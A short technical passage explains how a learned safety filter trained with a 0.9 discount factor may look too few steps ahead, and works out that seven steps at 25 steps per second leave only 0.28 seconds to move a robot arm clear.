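The filter may also not have looked far enough ahead. It was trained with a discount factor of 0.9. In the earlier example, that value could make a car certain to hit a wall look safe from seven steps away. This filter runs at 25 steps per second, so seven steps last 0.28 seconds, which leaves little time to move an arm out of the way.
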